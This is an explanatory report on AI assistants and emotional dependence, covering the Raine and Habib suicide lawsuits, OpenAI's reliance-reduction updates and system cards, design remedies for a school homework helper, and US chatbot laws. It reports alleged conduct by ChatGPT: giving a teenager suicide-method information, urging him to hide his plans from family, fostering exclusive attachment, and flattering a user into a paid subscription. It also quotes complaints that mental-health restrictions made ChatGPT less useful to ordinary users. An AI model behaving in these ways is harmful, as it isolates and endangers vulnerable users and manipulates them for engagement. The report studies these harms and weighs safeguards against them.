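The company published that admission on the day the parents of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued it and Altman in San Francisco. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework, asking about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs in September 2024. According to the complaint, he used it in October to study the rules for teenage drivers, and by November he was using it to explore music and jiu-jitsu.

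Late that autumn, Adam asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. According to the complaint, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but did not suggest a mental health professional. He then told it about the deaths of his dog and grandmother. When he later said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied, "Your brother might love you, but he's only met the version of you" that Adam let him see. It allegedly added that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

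The complaint alleges that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day that month to more than 300 a day by April. He wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden. He died on 11 April 2025. In September, his father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing that a homework helper had turned into a confidant and then a "suicide coach".

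The family blames features that, according to their complaint, OpenAI designed to create dependency: memory, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery and constant availability. The family also alleges that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. The new instruction was to give users a space to feel "heard and understood", and not to change the subject or leave the conversation.

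In its published instructions, OpenAI also told the model to offer crisis resources and encourage people to seek support. The family argues that in practice ChatGPT kept conversing with Adam when it should have been getting him to someone who could help.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company argued that he had shown serious signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require parental consent for under-18s and forbid users to bypass the safeguards.

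Both sides could be right about the logs, since thousands of chats could contain both a hundred referrals and the replies that the family quotes. Adam's earlier history also doesn't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, because a bad reply can do the most harm to someone already at risk.

The case is still open. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with eleven other suits so that one court could handle their shared questions. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

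By 1 December there were 33 suits in the group, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules for defective products.

In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for school, photo captions and questions about faith. His family's suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas he had not asked about. He died by suicide in April 2026.

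However, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing Mathias's family, quotes his father as describing "a few conversations" over three months, whereas Adam had thousands of chats. The alleged harm to Mathias also came from ideas rather than from an exclusive friendship, so his case is weaker evidence about perceived care. But his last conversations took place two months after ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o, so if the allegations are true, the danger remained without that model.

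### Why cause is hard to establish

Lonely people are more likely than others to seek support from an AI, which can make an assistant look harmful even if it has no effect. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people confide in an assistant, and so do a quarter of the other 800. A third of the people who confide in an assistant are then lonely, compared with a seventh of those who don't, even if the assistant made no one lonelier.

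| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in an assistant | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Don't | 100 | 600 | 14% |

In this example, people who confide in the assistant are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the assistant has had no effect on anyone. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the report by Pataranutaporn and colleagues that 72.1% of the forum's users were single. Having an AI partner might keep people from looking for a human one, or single people might be more likely to want an AI partner.

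Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people at random to use an assistant or not, but that doesn't work for the worst outcomes. Suppose a certain kind of crisis happens to 1 in 100,000 people a year and confiding in an assistant doubles the risk. In a year-long trial with a million people in each group, researchers would expect 10 cases in one group and 20 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The trial by OpenAI and MIT lasted a month and ended with 981 people. No ethics board would approve a trial designed to wait for such crises.

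Counting tragedies doesn't solve the problem either, because when hundreds of millions of people use a product every week, some of those who die by suicide will have used it shortly beforehand, even if it does no harm. Cases in which an assistant helped someone through the night are even harder to count, because they don't lead to lawsuits.

The conversations themselves are better evidence. For instance, they can show whether an assistant urged a boy to keep a secret from his family, though not what he would have done if it hadn't. But usually only the users and the companies can read them. The public sees the extracts that lawyers choose, and each side in the Raine case has chosen different ones.

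OpenAI could use its own records, without running an experiment, to estimate how much distress the withdrawal of GPT-4o caused and how long it lasted. The company took the model away from lonely and sociable users alike, so it could compare how people who had confided in GPT-4o and people who had only coded with it used ChatGPT before and after the week of the withdrawal. It would still have to find a way to do this without violating users' privacy.

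### What outsiders may get wrong

Many people in these relationships think outsiders misunderstand them. One forum member, who found the AI more helpful than any therapist or counsellor, wrote, "I do not consider our relationship to be 'unhealthy.'" This person pointed out that an AI partner would never abuse them, cheat on them or take their money.

Some of these people clearly know what they are talking to, though critics often assume they have lost sight of it. One forum member regularly questioned an AI partner about the code and probabilities behind its replies, and reported that "The transparency keeps me grounded" and that it had made the feelings stronger. The forum bans debate about whether AI is conscious because its moderators think the subject distracts from members' experiences.

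These people are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them. They are less able to judge what the relationship has replaced, because they can't observe the friendships they might have formed without it. Outsiders can't observe those friendships either, and they don't feel the comfort. The member who rejected the word "unhealthy" also wrote, "I need him." Many happily married people would say the same about their husbands, even though a critic could call it dependence.

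Outsiders may also cause some of the isolation they worry about. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that many members hid their relationships from family and friends because of the stigma, and someone had messaged one member to ask whether they were "mentally insane". People who expect that reaction have one more subject they can discuss only with the AI.

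## What can developers and operators change, and at what cost?

Developers and operators can change the wording of an assistant's replies, the training and testing of the model, and the product around it. Every change has a drawback, because the warmth that makes people attached also comforts them. Wording is the easiest to change, since a school can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon.

### Three answers to the same pupil

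When the pupil wrote about her quarrel, the homework helper first replied, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. I'm here for you." The school could remove the claim to feel sorry and the promise of company, and the helper could still respond to what she wrote. The table compares a reply without either to a more effusive one and a cold one.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Relational | "I'm so sorry, I hate that this happened to you! I'm here whenever you want to talk. Your introduction is already great, and we'll make it even better together." |
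| Cold | "Personal matters are outside the scope of this tool. Move the point about ambition to the first sentence." |
| Kind, with no claimed feeling | "It's hard to concentrate after falling out with a best friend. One change would help this introduction: put your point about ambition first. Is there someone at home you could talk to about Friday?" |

We can predict the effects of the relational reply fairly well from experiments on style. The pupil would probably feel closer to the helper, see it more as a friend and miss it more when it was gone, but she might not find it any more useful. She should also be wary of the praise, since models trained to be warm made more mistakes.

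The cold reply might hurt the pupil less than its tone suggests, if adults' reactions are a guide. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and rated them about 0.2 points more engaging with each session. Straight after a conversation, their mood was only 2.5 percentage points lower than that of people who had talked to a warm version. But the cold versions in the trial still discussed people's problems, whereas the cold reply in the table turns the pupil away just after she has confided something. She could easily take that as a snub.

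None of these experiments tested a reply like the third. The closest was the "transparent" chatbot that Kim and colleagues showed to adolescents, but it repeatedly called itself "AI" and denied having feelings, which the third reply doesn't do.

The kind reply may not make her any less attached. In the trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, possibly because moderately warm replies contain little that a user would reject as false. A reply with no false claims might be even easier to accept. The better argument for the kind reply is that it is honest. The helper claims nothing untrue, and the school makes no promise it can't keep. The reply also reminds the pupil that she could talk to a person.

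### Twenty-eight ways to sound less human

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed list of wording changes that could make a chatbot seem less human. They found nine kinds in earlier research, such as removing the word "I" or stating that the system is an AI. They then asked 350 Americans to read four chatbot replies each, mark whatever seemed human, and rewrite the replies to seem less so. At least one reader marked something in about 80% of the 700 replies. The rewrites brought the list to 28 kinds.

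Some of the participants' deletions would suit a homework helper, such as those of expressions of sympathy, compliments to the user and claims about the past. But participants also removed advice, unrequested explanations and questions about the user's opinion, because these suggested thought or curiosity. Those deletions would ruin the helper, since a tutor that can't ask "What do you think Macbeth is afraid of?" has lost a basic method of teaching. Some participants thought that even responding to the user was human-like, though they accepted that the system had to respond. A school therefore has reason to remove claims of feeling and promises of company, but it also has good reason to keep the questions, so it shouldn't try to make its helper as unlike a human as possible.

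A single phrase can also give several impressions at once. "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, empathy with the user and a self that has both, so deleting it removes all three. Other changes leave the false impression in place. When a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, one participant replaced "teenager" with "AI", which still implies that the program had a youth.

The changes on this list still need testing. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. Cheng and colleagues collected their participants' rewrites but did not test them on new readers. A change that makes text seem less human might still leave people just as dependent on the assistant.

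An operator can ask for different wording in its system prompt, but users can undo such instructions. If the pupil types "talk to me like a friend", the relational reply may return. A developer can make the change harder to undo through training.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, partly to reduce emotional reliance. The company had written a detailed guide to good and bad replies for users who show signs of exclusive attachment, and it used the guide to train the model and measure the results. The update also covered psychosis and suicide, and more than 170 clinicians helped with it by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising the company.

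OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer faulty replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer faulty replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from about 50% to 97% |

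OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the automated scores more exactly, as 0.507 and 0.976. The share of faulty replies therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%, while the clinicians found one less than half as large.

This gap is more puzzling because the update was compared with different models. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance when it launched in August. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, so they should have seen the larger improvement.

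One likely reason they didn't is that the automated grader applied the company's own definition of a good reply, which the model had also learned from. Clinicians can object to things the definition leaves out. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only about three quarters of replies, and the two tests may have used conversations of different difficulty. The 42% is probably the safer guide to how much a thoughtful outsider would notice.

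OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to people shows how much warmth its standard allows. The reply says "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", offers to be there anytime, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people. That question might help the user think about the problem, or it might start another long conversation with ChatGPT. A school that didn't want its assistant to claim feelings or promise company would have to rewrite the reply.

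All three results are also counts of ChatGPT's replies, so they show that it encouraged reliance less often, but not that anyone relied on it less.

The update had a drawback for other users. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards* quotes a post in which Sam Altman said the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He was describing the restrictions as a whole, so the post doesn't show how much the work on reliance contributed.

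A company can also leave a model as it is and send difficult conversations to another one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The user may get a more careful reply, but may also notice the tone change just after confiding something. Activation capping, which pulls a model back towards its usual character, would avoid switching models, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

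### The system cards of 2026

Developers publish system cards, or model cards, to describe a new model and how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. If the model recognises that a teenager may need more support, it should encourage them to turn to parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust.

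OpenAI tested replies to under-18s in six areas, including emotional reliance. Astra scored higher in all six than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The company chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI also ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, and those protections depend on knowing or predicting the user's age. A school that builds its own helper on an OpenAI model can't assume its pupils will be treated like teenagers using ChatGPT. The school could state the pupils' ages in the system prompt, then test whether the replies change.

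Anthropic's results show why operators should check this. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that some replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely solved the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. The safety instructions in that prompt also helped in tests of the later Claude Mythos 5.1. A school that builds a helper on Claude writes its own system prompt, so it may get the model without those instructions.

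Anthropic includes users' well-being in its standard safety tests, but well-being is broader than reliance, and a model could handle a crisis well and still encourage dependence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes tests of abilities such as reasoning, using tools and working in several languages. Even from excellent results on those tests, a school could not tell whether its pupils might become attached to the model. Schools choosing a supplier should ask for results on emotional reliance, preferably from the model's conversations with people their pupils' age.

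### Why a test needs many turns

Suppose a helper offers to be available "anytime" in 2% of its replies. If the school tested only single replies, it would probably think the problem is rare. But if each reply carries the same independent risk, a pupil who receives 40 replies over a few evenings has about a 55% chance of seeing the offer at least once (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55).

In a real conversation, one intimate reply can make the next more likely, and persona drift takes time to develop. Freire and colleagues also mention evidence that models can become less accurate in long conversations. A test that ends after one reply may miss these problems.

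Some failures appear only across a series of replies. "That sounds hard. Do you want to tell me more?" is a reasonable response to a pupil who has had a bad day. But if the helper asks it every night for three weeks and never mentions another person, it is encouraging her to rely on it. A grader who judged each reply separately would pass them all, so the tester has to read the whole sequence, including what happens when the pupil returns the next day with memory switched on.

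Developers can automate part of this testing by having another model play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a mental health test that uses simulated users who make things difficult for the model. A school could do the same on a small scale, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. A language model playing a fifteen-year-old may confide in neat paragraphs when a real teenager would write "whatever its fine".

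Even if the school's tests find no fault, there may still be one. If a fault occurs in 3% of conversations, there is about a 5% chance that it won't appear in any of 100 test conversations (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred conversations without a fault are more reassuring for a school with 300 pupils than for a supplier with 100,000, because a missed fault could affect many more of the supplier's pupils.

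### A notice when the subject changes

Shi and colleagues propose that an assistant tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. They also propose that companies warn new users that such support may develop and could make them less inclined to turn to other people. They want the law to require both notices, but any operator could add them voluntarily.

The notice is supposed to interrupt the shift from asking the assistant for help with a task to confiding in it, at the point where users are least likely to notice the change. The pupil knows that the helper is a program, but she may not have noticed that she has stopped working on her essay. Telling people something new seems to work better than reminding them that a chatbot is an AI, which had no detectable effect in the banner trial. But nobody has shown that this notice works.

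It would also need a classifier, which would make mistakes because a pupil writing about Lady Macbeth's guilt uses many of the same words as one writing about her own. If notices keep appearing during ordinary essays, pupils will learn to ignore them. A well-timed notice could be worse, because a pupil who has just admitted that she cried may read "This conversation has become personal" as a complaint.

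Offering the pupil a choice would probably feel less like a reprimand. The helper could ask whether she wants to return to the essay or would like the name of someone at school to talk to. This design is also untested, but it at least gives her something to do next.

### Limits on memory

Shi and colleagues also want to cap cross-session memory in emotionally supportive conversations, because they think it makes the assistant more familiar and speeds up attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues seems to contradict them, since memory made little difference in it. But the result is stronger for some outcomes than for others:

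| Outcome | Effect of memory |
|---|---|
| How likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was | None detected |
| Emotional and social health | None detected |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | Slightly higher (+2.98 points out of 100) |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | Slightly higher (+4.53 points out of 100) |

The paper's discussion gives only a general summary of the results on attachment, which is the outcome a cap should reduce. Memory improved some signs of a good relationship but mostly made no difference. The trial is therefore good evidence that memory doesn't make people like an assistant more within a month, and weaker evidence about attachment.

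The trial was also short and included only adults, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on teenagers over a school year. But memory had much smaller effects than warm wording did, so an operator would do better to change phrases like "I'm here for you" before capping memory.

There are better reasons to limit memory in a homework helper. If the helper never stored a pupil's quarrel, it can't later ask "Did you two make up?", and the school has less personal information to protect. The drawback is that a pupil who wants to continue a personal conversation must explain everything again.

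Removing an assistant's memory later is riskier than leaving it out from the start. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) point out in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that people who use companion apps can experience forgotten details as a disruption to the relationship rather than as a technical fault. They recommend giving users control over what the system remembers. A school could store only each pupil's course and set texts by default, which would keep most of the convenience that led it to switch memory on.

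### Breaks and session limits

In its October 2025 changes, OpenAI added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, and it now specifically encourages teenagers to take breaks too. Operators can also end a session after a fixed time or number of turns, as Microsoft did with Bing. Starting a new session also clears text that might have led the model to depart from its usual character.

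Such limits can reduce very heavy use, but the trial by OpenAI and MIT suggests that short daily conversations can also change whom people confide in. Someone who confides in an assistant for ten minutes every night would never see a reminder that appears after an hour.

A strict limit also affects people who are just working. The pupil could barely finish an introduction in five turns. The worst time to end a session would be just after a pupil had written something frightening, so any limit should have an exception for signs of danger, with a person or a crisis service to take over. OpenAI's gentle reminder avoids that problem because users can ignore it, but that also makes it less effective at limiting use.

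### Sending pupils to people

Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants should regularly encourage users to share their concerns with a friend, a relative or a professional. Developers can train a model to do this in general terms, but a pupil can easily skip advice like "Talk to a trusted adult". A school can have the assistant say where to go, for example "Ms Okafor is in the counselling room from 8.30 tomorrow".

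There is little evidence on how often people follow such suggestions. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so an operator can't judge a referral by whether it was shown. Making the referral easier to act on may matter more. The school well-being service Alongside lets students share a summary of their chat with a counsellor, and a homework helper could offer the same. Fewer pupils might accept the offer there, since they came for help with homework.

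Repeated referrals can also become annoying. If the pupil mentions her friend in six messages and the helper recommends Ms Okafor each time, she may conclude that it isn't responding to what she writes. A sensible rule would be to suggest someone once, then again if the problem returns on another day or becomes more serious. The burden falls mainly on the school, which has to make Ms Okafor available.

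### Settings for minors and review by staff

The strictest setting for minors rules out all personal conversation. Common Sense Media, in its assessment of Gemini with teen protections, advises that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship, including mental health or emotional support. Character.AI, a companion app, began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. A homework helper under a complete ban would give something like the cold reply in the table whenever a pupil mentioned her personal life.

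OpenAI's approach is less strict. It has special rules for under-18s and gives parents tools to manage their child's use, but it still allows supportive replies. Parents may value the control, but a pupil who thinks her parents might read her conversations may not tell the helper about problems at home.

Review by school staff involves the same conflict. Someone who reads flagged conversations can notice when a pupil is in danger or the helper is answering badly. The workload may be manageable, since Securly flagged an average of about 18 interactions per district over three months for possible self-harm, violence or bullying. Large districts would have many more, and flagging signs of attachment as well would add to the number.

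Pupils should know who can read what they type. Telling them may lead some to use an assistant on their own phones, where no one at school would see anything. But hiding it from them would be worse, because a pupil might find out that the school's assistant was less private than her friend only after staff had read about her quarrel.

### When a boundary feels like rejection

All of these limits are riskiest for isolated pupils. If the helper is the only thing that responds kindly to a boy all day, reading "personal matters are outside the scope of this tool" could feel like one more rejection. He may stop asking for help, or go to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

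Research on teenagers gives this objection some support. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts by users of Character.AI who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it because they were struggling with their mental health, lacked supportive relationships or wanted somewhere to talk without being judged. The later study by Namvarpour and colleagues, which covered 3,930 posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

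The posts also describe what can happen without limits. Teenagers wrote about losing sleep, doing worse at school and damaging their relationships, and some described trying to stop and then going back. The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the posts can't show how many teenagers have such problems. They also concern a companion app, which encourages attachment far more openly than a homework helper does. Still, the posts make it hard to argue that an isolated teenager is always better off if the chatbot continues.

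Some teenagers stopped using Character.AI after it became more restrictive. Others stopped when they recognised the harm or became more involved in life offline, and many said they wanted healthier habits. These reports suggest that restrictions can help someone leave, but they may also reflect who was still posting on the Character.AI forum. A teenager who was upset by the restrictions and moved to another app had less reason to write about it there.

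But an assistant can set a limit without refusing abruptly. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a design framework called CARE (comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit). The last two apply most directly here. The kind reply in the table recognises the pupil's difficulty and continues to help her without offering to become her confidant. She can accept or ignore the suggestion to talk to someone.

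It is better to make the assistant reserved but kind from the start, because a pupil who has heard "I'm here for you" every night since September will notice when it stops. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for this approach, since people liked the colder versions more as the month went on. For pupils who are already attached, a gradual change with advance notice seems safer than a sudden one. In their later study, Namvarpour and colleagues similarly call for emotional as well as technical support when people leave an AI companion.

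These replies address the objection that a refusal is cold better than they address the more serious worry that some pupils have nobody to go to. Even the kind reply in the table assumes there is someone at home to talk to, and that suggestion could be useless or painful for a boy whose father is the problem. The helper can't know each pupil's situation, so it should also mention someone at school, and the school has to make sure that person has time to listen.

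### A sequence for the operator of a homework helper

A school or supplier could put the most useful of these remedies in place in this order.

1. **Decide what the helper is for.** Choose what it should do when a pupil mentions a personal problem, who will read flagged conversations and whom it should recommend. This is a judgement, because no experiment can settle how much comfort a school should offer through a program.
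2. **Write the instruction.** It could read: "If a pupil mentions a personal problem, acknowledge it in one sentence based on what they wrote. Don't claim to have feelings or promise to be available. Continue helping with the work. If the pupil seems upset, give the counsellor's name and hours." Trials with adults show that relationship-seeking replies increase attachment without making an assistant more helpful. The exact wording is a judgement.
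3. **Limit memory to schoolwork.** The case for this rests mainly on privacy and common sense. The evidence that it would reduce attachment is weak.
4. **Test long conversations.** Run at least 100, beginning with homework and becoming personal after a few messages. Include some that continue over several days, and read them whole. Good evidence supports testing many turns, since many human-like behaviours first appear after the first reply. The topics and the standard for passing are judgements.
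5. **Repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.** Developers' own accounts show that an update can alter a model's tone. Warn pupils about a noticeable change, as the distress over GPT-4o suggests that some may mind.
6. **Watch for pupils who keep returning to talk about themselves.** Average session length can hide them or make them look like a success. Count how many pupils have personal conversations in several different weeks, and how many of them the school has reached. The number that should prompt action is a judgement, but the operator should choose it before seeing the results.

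## What does the law ask of assistants not sold as companions?

Besides deciding what its homework helper should do when a pupil confides in it, a school may have legal duties. In the United States, these depend largely on whether the law counts the helper as a companion chatbot, even though it wasn't sold as one. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The criteria vary by state and can include what the chatbot is for, what it can do or how it behaves with users.

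### California's test of capability

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't mention the maker's intent. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises that a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether the law covers it, unless the chatbot fits an exemption.

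SB 243 exempts these products:

- a bot "used only" for customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information
- a bot in a video game that keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

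The table applies the definition to three products.

| Product | Why SB 243 might cover it | Why it might not | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant such as ChatGPT | It can comfort people and remember them, and many people use it for that | Its maker offers it mainly for work and study | Covered |
| School's homework helper | It can do the same, and no exemption mentions education | Help with an essay might count as "productivity and analysis" | Uncertain |
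| Airline's customer-service bot | It may sympathise with a stranded passenger | The law exempts bots used only for customer service | Probably not covered |

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, gave ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law would cover. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was less certain. According to its *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies may struggle to tell which products are covered, particularly general-purpose ones. The paper also raises the question of whether a customer who keeps returning to the same service bot has a "sustained" relationship with it.

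Whether the homework helper is exempt may depend on whether the law considers the school's use or the pupils'. The school uses it only for schoolwork, but the pupil also used it to talk about her quarrel. If pupils' use counts, the school could lose its exemption because a few of them confided in the helper. Switching off memory would strengthen the school's case but would not settle it, because the law treats a lasting relationship as one way of meeting social needs, and it isn't clear that there must be one for the law to apply.

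### What a Californian operator has to do

SB 243 places its duties on the "operator", defined as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. OpenAI is plainly the operator of ChatGPT. For a homework helper, the definition fits the supplier or the school better than the developer whose training made the model sound sympathetic. SB 243 doesn't define "person", so it is unclear whether a public school district counts as one.

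If the law covers the helper, its operator must:

- tell users that it is an AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours of a continuing conversation to take a break
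- take reasonable measures to keep sexual material away from those minors
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The crisis procedure could matter a great deal to a pupil in danger. But no duty on the list directly concerns attachment, and a pupil who confides in the helper for ten minutes a night would never see the three-hour reminder.

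California has since gone further. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, which include limits on chatbot sessions. On 31 August, the Assembly had passed SB 1119, which would amend the section of SB 243 that contains most of these duties (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). An operator should therefore check the current code rather than the 2025 text.

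### New York, Oregon and Washington

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following: remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

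The homework helper's "Welcome back! Did you two make up?" comes close to meeting all three conditions. It recalls Friday's quarrel, asks about it unprompted and continues a personal conversation. But the school could reply that nobody designed the helper to simulate a relationship. The outcome would depend on whether "designed" refers to the school's purpose or to the features it switched on. The maker of a general assistant could also rely on the exemption if it markets the product mainly for work. In New York, unlike in California, turning off memory between sessions would probably take the helper outside the definition.

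Operators covered by the law must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Besides the three-hourly reminders mentioned earlier, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not appear more than once a day. A pupil who confided in a covered assistant for ten minutes a night would therefore see the opening notice but not the later reminders.

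Oregon and Washington passed their laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. FPF's *The Rest of the West* compares them with California's:

| Law | What decides whether it applies | What that means for the homework helper |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | What the chatbot can do | Uncertain, because of the words "used only" |
| New York | A design to simulate a relationship through certain behaviours | Probably outside, though its replies may match the behaviours |
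| Oregon, SB 1546 | Whether it actually shows similar behaviours | Inside, if it remembers pupils, raises their feelings and keeps personal conversations going |
| Washington, HB 2225 | What the chatbot can do, with an exemption for narrow educational tools | Outside only if it doesn't offer open-ended companionship |

Of these exemptions, only Washington's was written with education in mind, and FPF warns that more interactive tutoring systems may not qualify for it. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could also easily fall under Washington's law unintentionally.

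Summaries of these laws can make them seem narrower than they are. For example, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most of them exempt AI whose primary purpose is not companionship. That fairly describes New York's exemption, but a school in California that relied on it could wrongly conclude that its assistant is exempt, because California exempts AI only if it is used solely for other purposes.

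The two newer laws also regulate what the assistant says. In replies to minors, Washington restricts excessive praise, imitation of an emotional relationship, encouragement to return for emotional support, and anything that promotes isolation from family. From January, a homework helper that tells a pupil "You can talk to me anytime" could be breaking the law, if the law covers it. "You're handling this so well" might count as excessive praise, but the law doesn't define the term. Oregon forbids replies to minors that "simulate emotional dependence", but doesn't define that phrase either. These rules address the appearance of care much more directly than California's disclosure requirements do.

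Washington also requires hourly notices for minors, while California and Oregon require them every three hours. Oregon's rules for minors apply when an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, whereas California's require actual knowledge. This difference matters more to the makers of general assistants than to schools, which know their pupils' ages.

Other laws apply whether or not an assistant is sold as a companion. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Tennessee prohibits any AI system from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. This rule covers homework helpers and companion apps alike, but it requires very little of providers when users already know they are talking to an AI.

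FPF lists the SAFE Bots Act, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act among the bills on chatbots and minors before Congress in spring 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, that would ban AI companions for minors. The definition of a companion matters even more for a ban than for a disclosure rule. If Congress defined companions by capability, as California does, a ban aimed at Character.AI could also stop a teenager from using ChatGPT for chemistry.

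### Florida's case against ChatGPT

States can also use consumer protection law, which doesn't require them to show that a product is a companion. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a statute against unfair, deceptive and unconscionable business practices. Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns violence, medical advice and children's data, but it also contains a theory of how an assistant makes people dependent.

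Florida argues that ChatGPT imitates empathy, calls itself "I" and agrees with almost everything, so users start to treat it as a friend. The state says they then tell it more and stay longer, which gives OpenAI more conversations to train on and leads some users to buy a more expensive subscription. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do this.

The complaint's fullest example is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school and was musing about mathematics with ChatGPT. It allegedly told him that he was close to a historic discovery and needed a paid subscription to work out the theory, so he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of their communications. This is a vivid case of sycophancy, and the payment fits Florida's theory. But the complaint describes Brooks as drawn in by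 praise for his ideas, so his case is weaker evidence that imitated sympathy has the same effect.

Some of the research Florida cites also supports its complaint less than it appears to. To show that teenagers are becoming attached to "AI such as ChatGPT", the complaint cites Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, but the teenagers in that study were writing about Character.AI. It also cites the trial by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness, but that link doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness.

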